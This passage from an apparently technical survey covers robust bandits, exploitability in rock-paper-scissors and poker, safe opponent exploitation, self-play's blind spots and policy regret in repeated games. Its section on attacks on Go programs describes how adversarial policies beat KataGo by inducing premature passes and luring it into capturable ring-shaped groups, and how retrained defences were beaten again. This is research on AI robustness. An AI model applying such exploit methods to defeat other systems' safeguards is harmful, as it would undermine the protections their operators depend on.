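- dec(ε) is the decision-estimation coefficient. It measures how far the Player's forecast reward can fall short of the benchmark of hypotheses that remain, on average, within distance ε of its forecasts.

When each hypothesis is a set of distributions, accurate forecasts can stay too optimistic indefinitely, which cannot happen with ordinary hypotheses. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, an action earns at least 0.7. If the action always earns 0.8 and the Player keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high in every round. The bound must therefore include α as well as β.

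To control both, Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market. Every hypothesis has a bettor who bets against forecasts outside that hypothesis's sets, and a pessimistic bettor bets against overly optimistic forecasts. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts were persistently wrong, some bettor would eventually own more than the total, which is impossible.

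For N hypotheses, this gives β ≤ ln(2N/δ) and an α of order √T. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is 14.5 and α is about 5,400. If dec(ε) = ε, the regret is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 per round.

The regret rate depends on how quickly dec(ε) shrinks with ε. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, and if dec(ε) is proportional to √ε, the regret is of order T^(3/4). The known lower bounds do not match these rates, but they show that if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

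#### Decision processes without hindsight

This notion of regret makes some otherwise intractable problems learnable. In the decision processes of Schlisselberg and colleagues, regret relative to the best policy in hindsight could grow exponentially with the number of steps that Nature controls. Appel and Kosoy let Nature choose from an unknown set at every step and obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, for T episodes with H steps, S states and A actions. The bound is polynomial because the Player only has to match the best guarantee, not the best policy in hindsight.

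An earlier bound for the same problem grew as T^(2/3). After adjusting for different reward scales and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. For five states and two actions, this threshold is about 156,000 episodes.

#### Small and large sets of actions

With only a few actions, the Player may not need any hypotheses. In each round, the action with the best guarantee has an expected loss no higher than the benchmark, so a Player with low ordinary regret against every fixed action also meets the benchmark. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's regret is at most about 235, or 0.024 per round. This bound holds even if B has probability 0.35 and all the hypotheses are false.

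Hypotheses help when there are too many actions to try separately, but the computation can then be difficult. Appel and Kosoy do not address this computational problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In this case, actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy certain linear equations. For example, a hypothesis might fix the total sales of two products at each price but let Nature decide how the total splits between them.

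The algorithm keeps a record, in the form of an ellipsoid, of the combinations of actions and average outcomes that Nature has produced so far. It proceeds in blocks:

1. The Player scores each action by its worst outcome, giving less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid, and picks the action with the best score.
2. It repeats this action until the average outcome in the block is too far from the ellipsoid.
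3. It enlarges the ellipsoid to take account of this average and starts a new block.

Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so there are about ln T blocks. A parameter λ sets how strongly the score in step 1 discounts outcomes far from the ellipsoid. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order λ ln T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T balances the two terms and gives regret of order √T. A simpler version with blocks of fixed length has regret of order T^(2/3). The Player never has to identify the true hypothesis completely, because outcomes that Nature never uses do no harm.

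Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite set) is enough, and so is letting the actions form a general polytope. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

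## Strategies trained against the wrong opponents

A Player who has watched its opponents may want to exploit their habits as well as protect itself. The population of opponents then serves as the assumed distribution. If that population changes a little, the TV bounds from earlier sections limit the loss. But an opponent who studies the Player's strategy first can choose the most damaging reply, however rare that reply was in the data.

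### Exploitability

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. From past rounds, the Player estimates that the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. If the estimate is right, always playing paper scores an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. Choosing each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against every opponent. This is the value of the game, the most the Player can guarantee.

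Paper's payoffs range from −1 to 1, so a TV error of ε in the assumed frequencies lowers its average payoff by at most 2ε. Paper stops being profitable at ε = 0.2 if the opponent moves to 40% rock and 40% scissors. An opponent who notices that the Player always plays paper will play only scissors, and the Player then loses 1 in every round.

The exploitability of a strategy σ measures this worst case:

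ex(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ),

where v is the value of the game, τ ranges over all strategies of the opponent, and u is the Player's expected payoff. It doesn't depend on any data about opponents.

As a simple compromise, the Player can play paper with probability λ and mix equally otherwise. This earns 0.4λ against the assumed opponent and has exploitability λ. A better compromise drops scissors and keeps some rock:

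| Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff against the assumed opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (λ = 1/3) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

The third strategy earns twice as much as the second for the same risk. Its rocks beat the scissors that would beat paper, and it never plays scissors, which would lose to the opponent's frequent rocks.

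### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, find such compromises by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the assumed strategy with probability p and may otherwise play anything. The Player doesn't know which case applies. Its equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. Setting p = 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and p = 1 gives a best response to the assumed strategy. In effect, the Player faces an ambiguity set of all opponents who follow the assumed strategy with probability at least p.

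In the example, the response is the equal mix when p is below 5/9, the third strategy in the table when p is between 5/9 and 5/6, and always paper when p is above 5/6.

Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability than the response σ earns more against the model. Let ε be the exploitability of σ and v the value of the game. The free part of the opponent minimizes σ's payoff, so σ earns v − ε against it. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against the same free part. If it also earned more than σ against the model, it would earn more in the modified game overall, and σ would not be an equilibrium strategy there.

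#### Poker experiments

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states. They computed strategies in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and has 6.45 billion states. To model a program, they typically recorded it playing five million hands against a player that called and raised at random, then counted how often it chose each action in each situation.

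They built a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven programs, choosing p so that the second kind had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. Each strategy then played its target, the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven targets:

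| Target | Best response: target | Best response: average of the others | Restricted response: target | Restricted response: average of the others | Near-equilibrium program: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

A60 is a weak program, yet every best response designed for a different program lost to it. Limiting exploitability to 100 millibets reduced the possible gain against A60 by almost three quarters, but reduced it by only about 5% against S1399.

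Even a small error in the opponent model can substantially reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1239 won 106 millibets per hand against it, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239. With restricted responses, winnings fell less, from 111 to 105.

Choosing among several counter-strategies during play did not make up for bad ones. In matches of 1,000 hands, Johanson and colleagues had a bandit algorithm choose from either a set of four best responses or a set of four restricted responses. Against two competition programs they had not used for modelling, the restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the best responses performed poorly.

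#### Sparse data

Using a single p assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows this assumption failing against Orange, a slightly too aggressive opponent from which a counter-strategy could win at most 28 millibets per game in the simplified game. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable.

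Even a million games that Orange played against itself were useless as data. Orange avoided many situations in those games, and for those situations the model used its default assumption that Orange would call. Games against Probe, a player that never folds, covered many more situations.

The data-biased response uses a separate probability for each situation, based on the number n of observations there. One version is

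P_max · min(n/10, 1),

where P_max sets the overall trust in the model. Another is P_max · n/(n + 1). With three observations and P_max = 1, these give 0.3 and 0.75. If n = 0, the opponent may do anything in that situation, so the Player prepares for the worst case and needs no default.

The second rule also has a Bayesian interpretation. Johanson and Bowling show that when P_max = 1, the rule maximises the Player's worst-case payoff over a set of priors, each given the weight of at most one observation in every situation.

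Both rules avoided the overfitting. The first gained little from 100 or 1,000 observed games, but it became only marginally more exploitable when P_max was below 1. It could also learn from games Orange played against itself, although games against Probe worked better. A rule that used the full P_max after a single observation still overfitted, so sampling error contributed to the overfitting along with the gaps in the data.

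### Risking only past gains

A Player using a restricted response risks a loss in every round. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies a stricter requirement, that the Player's expected total over the match be at least the value of the game times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The Player may therefore risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

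The Player keeps a budget k, which starts at 0. In each round, it

1. chooses the strategy σ_t that earns the most against its model among those with exploitability of at most k,
2. observes the opponent's move b_t and adds u(σ_t, b_t) − v to k.

The change in step 2 can't be lower than −k, so the budget never falls below zero. After T rounds, the budget equals the sum of the Player's expected payoffs minus Tv, which proves the guarantee.

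The budget must be based on expected winnings instead of actual ones, because a win can come from luck and not from an opponent's mistake. Suppose the Player mixes equally in round 1 of rock-paper-scissors and, if it wins by luck, plays paper in round 2. An opponent who knows this will then play scissors. The Player's total is 0 if it won round 1, 0 on average if it tied, and −1 on average if it lost, so its expected total is −1/3.

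In rock-paper-scissors, the budget can never grow, because the equal mix earns exactly 0 against every move. But if the opponent could lose a round by failing to move in time, each failure would add 1 to the budget. The Player could use this on one round of paper, for an expected gain of 0.4, or on three rounds of the mix with 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, for an expected total gain of 0.8. In poker, the opponent's cards often stay hidden, so the Player may have to use the lowest value step 2 could have.

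This method requires the value of the game and strategies with known exploitability, which are hard to compute in large games. A later paper with a similar title, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), starts from an approximate equilibrium and guarantees only the worst-case payoff of that starting strategy. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true strategy with high probability, so its safety guarantee also holds with high probability. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that most earlier methods either keep the Player safe or tolerate errors in the model, but not both.

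### Why self-play can leave gaps

A program without data on opponents can train against copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, this can work very well. Suppose both sides play T rounds and have regrets R_1 and R_2 against their best fixed strategies. The Player's average strategy then has an exploitability of at most

(R_1 + R_2)/T.

Let ū be the Player's average payoff in training. Some fixed strategy earns at least v against the opponent's average strategy, so ū is at least v − R_1/T. No fixed strategy of the opponent could have held the Player's average payoff below ū − R_2/T. Combining these inequalities gives the bound (R_1 + R_2)/T, which is about 0.03 if both sides use Hedge for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

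The opponent's regret R_2 covers every strategy the opponent could have used, including ones it never tried. The training games don't show how those would have performed, so R_2 can be large even when training seems to go well.

For example, suppose the program always misplays a type of position that arises once in ten million self-play games. The position has a 90% chance of never occurring in a million training games. But an opponent who can steer towards it may reach it in every game. The frequency of the error in self-play is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable the program is.

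The bound also applies only to the average strategy. If each new version of a program is a best response to the previous one, it may cycle through rock, paper and scissors. Each version then has exploitability 1, even though the average of the versions is the equal mix. Fictitious play avoids this particular cycle by responding to the average of past moves. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a population of earlier strategies and train new ones against a mixture of them.

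*GARIP* (2026) tests another remedy, which pulls the program towards a running average of its past play. It then trains a fresh opponent against a frozen copy of the program to measure how easily the program can be exploited. In four small games, the remedy helped where plain self-play cycled, but in a game without cycling, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit.

### Attacks on Go programs, 2022–2024

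KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly from self-play. It combines a neural network with a search whose size researchers measure in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time. The adversaries could query the network on any position but could not see its weights.

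Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

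A second adversary, trained against the protected version with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate fell only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo to be much stronger than any human. Raising the search to 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, reduced KataGo's losses only to 72% of 50 games. If the two sides alternate colours, the game's value to each is 50%, so a win rate of 97.3% implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack would not give an upper limit on exploitability.

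The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness and was not a strong player. Other programs shared the weakness, and without further training the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

#### Three defences

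From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

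The table shows the results of ring attacks, with an adversary newly trained or adapted for each defended network. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest network of 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
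| The same December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training against a known attack usually worked against that attack. After nine rounds, the defended network lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had faced. But small changes to the shape of the ring, which hardly matter to a human, defeated it again. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the network, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The defence still provided some protection, as the same adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

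Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit.

The transformer results make it unlikely that convolutional networks caused the problem. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, because a program whose only opponent chooses moves the same way it does may never explore these positions. They did not test this directly, as they could have by training a Go program with PSRO.

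#### Newer results

These experiments used Go networks from May 2024 or earlier, so they do not establish how easily an adversary could beat a current one. The more recent *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents for a two-player fighting game, froze them and then trained an exploiter against each one. Against agents that had learned independently of each other, the exploiter won 96% of fights from one side and 91% from the other. PSRO and league training, which both use a population of opponents, improved robustness, but human testers still beat the agents rather consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

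*When Actions Disappear* (2026) changes the rules instead of the opponent's strategy. An adversary removes some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play, mostly in small poker games. In the largest game, with 5,531 states, the adversary's removals did 4.8 times as much damage as random ones, and further training did not help the agents recover.

Security tests with a fixed set of attacks have a similar limitation. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against adapting attackers did better on held-out tests than models trained against fixed attackers.

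### Opponents who react during play

Exploitability is measured against an opponent who already knows the Player's strategy, but other opponents adjust as the game goes on. Policy regret, unlike ordinary regret, accounts for how they would have reacted if the Player had used another fixed strategy from the start.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a version in which each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Suppose that a player who defects alone earns 0.8 and leaves the other with 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the first round and then copies the Player's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, two fixed ways of playing give:

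| Player's strategy | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 2,001 | 0 | 3,999 |

In each round, defecting earns 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Ordinary regret is therefore 0.2 times the number of rounds the Player cooperates, and it stays small only if the Player almost always defects. But then the opponent almost always defects too, so no strategy can keep both kinds of regret low in this game.

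*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two goals are incompatible in some settings. They are compatible if the opponent is also self-interested and uses a suitable low-regret algorithm. Tit-for-tat is not such an algorithm.

Policy regret includes exploitability as a special case. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers an opponent who always responds to the Player's current strategy with the reply that is worst for the Player. Against this opponent, the Player's policy regret relative to an equilibrium strategy is the sum of the exploitabilities of the strategies it used. For instance, always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors adds 1 to the regret each round.

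#### Limits on the opponent's memory

If the opponent never forgets, the Player may be unable to keep its policy regret low. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin before the game and lets the Player win every later round if the Player's first move matches the coin, but none if it doesn't. The matching move would have won every later round, and the Player has an even chance of missing it, so its expected policy regret is about half the number of rounds. Learning can't reduce this because the first move has already decided the later rounds.

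An opponent with memory m reacts only to the last m rounds. The Player can then divide the game into blocks of L rounds, play one action throughout each block and let EXP3 choose the actions. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect earlier actions. For K actions and losses between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

2√(KTL ln K) + mT/L.

With two actions, m = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the best block length L is about 416, and the bound on policy regret is about 72,000, or 0.072 per round. EXP3's bound on ordinary regret is only 0.0024 per round. The best L is proportional to T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

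*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents with bounded memory in games where the players cannot see the full state. The opponent also follows a fixed reaction rule here, so its reply stops changing once the Player has used the same policy for m episodes.

#### Repeated policy regret

A move can affect play long afterward even when players have short memories. If two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting forever, although each remembers only one round. Liu and colleagues therefore define repeated policy regret by keeping the opponents' reaction rules fixed and recalculating all the moves that would have followed under a comparison strategy. That strategy may itself react to past moves and change over time.

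They prove that average regret of this kind can vanish only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponents remember the past perfectly. Limiting memory to the last round is not enough, because players can use their own recent moves to store information about much earlier ones.

Their algorithms instead rely on the opponent's memory fading. In the main version of this condition, if two histories agree on the last k rounds, the opponent's probability of taking any given action may differ between them by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ^(k+1)), where γ is below 1. Tit-for-tat violates this condition because a single move by the Player can switch its probability of cooperating between 0 and 1.

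Liu and colleagues propose three methods:

| What the method minimises | Main additional requirement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated policy regret | A routine that solves non-convex optimisation problems | Possibly intractable |
| A local version, which changes the strategy in one round at a time | γ of at most 1/8 for two players | Rounds grow exponentially with the memory length used |
| Repeated policy regret | Slowly changing opponents, with all players continuing to try every action | Of order Δ/ε⁴ rounds for an average regret of ε |

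In the last row, Δ is the total change in the opponents' strategies and the comparison strategy over the game. Δ must grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

The requirement in the second row is strict. With γ = 1/8, an opponent who remembers one round can be at most 6.7 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the Player cooperates than after it defects. Even then, with two actions per player and a comparison strategy whose total change is 1, the bound takes roughly 100 million rounds to fall to about 0.1 per term, ignoring constants and logarithms.

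These methods can nevertheless lead to outcomes that minimising ordinary regret rules out. Liu and colleagues show that two players who both use tit-for-tat have low repeated policy regret and earn 0.6 per round, whereas players with low ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2. In their experiments, minimising the new measures led to more cooperation in games such as stag hunt, where both players do best if they cooperate.
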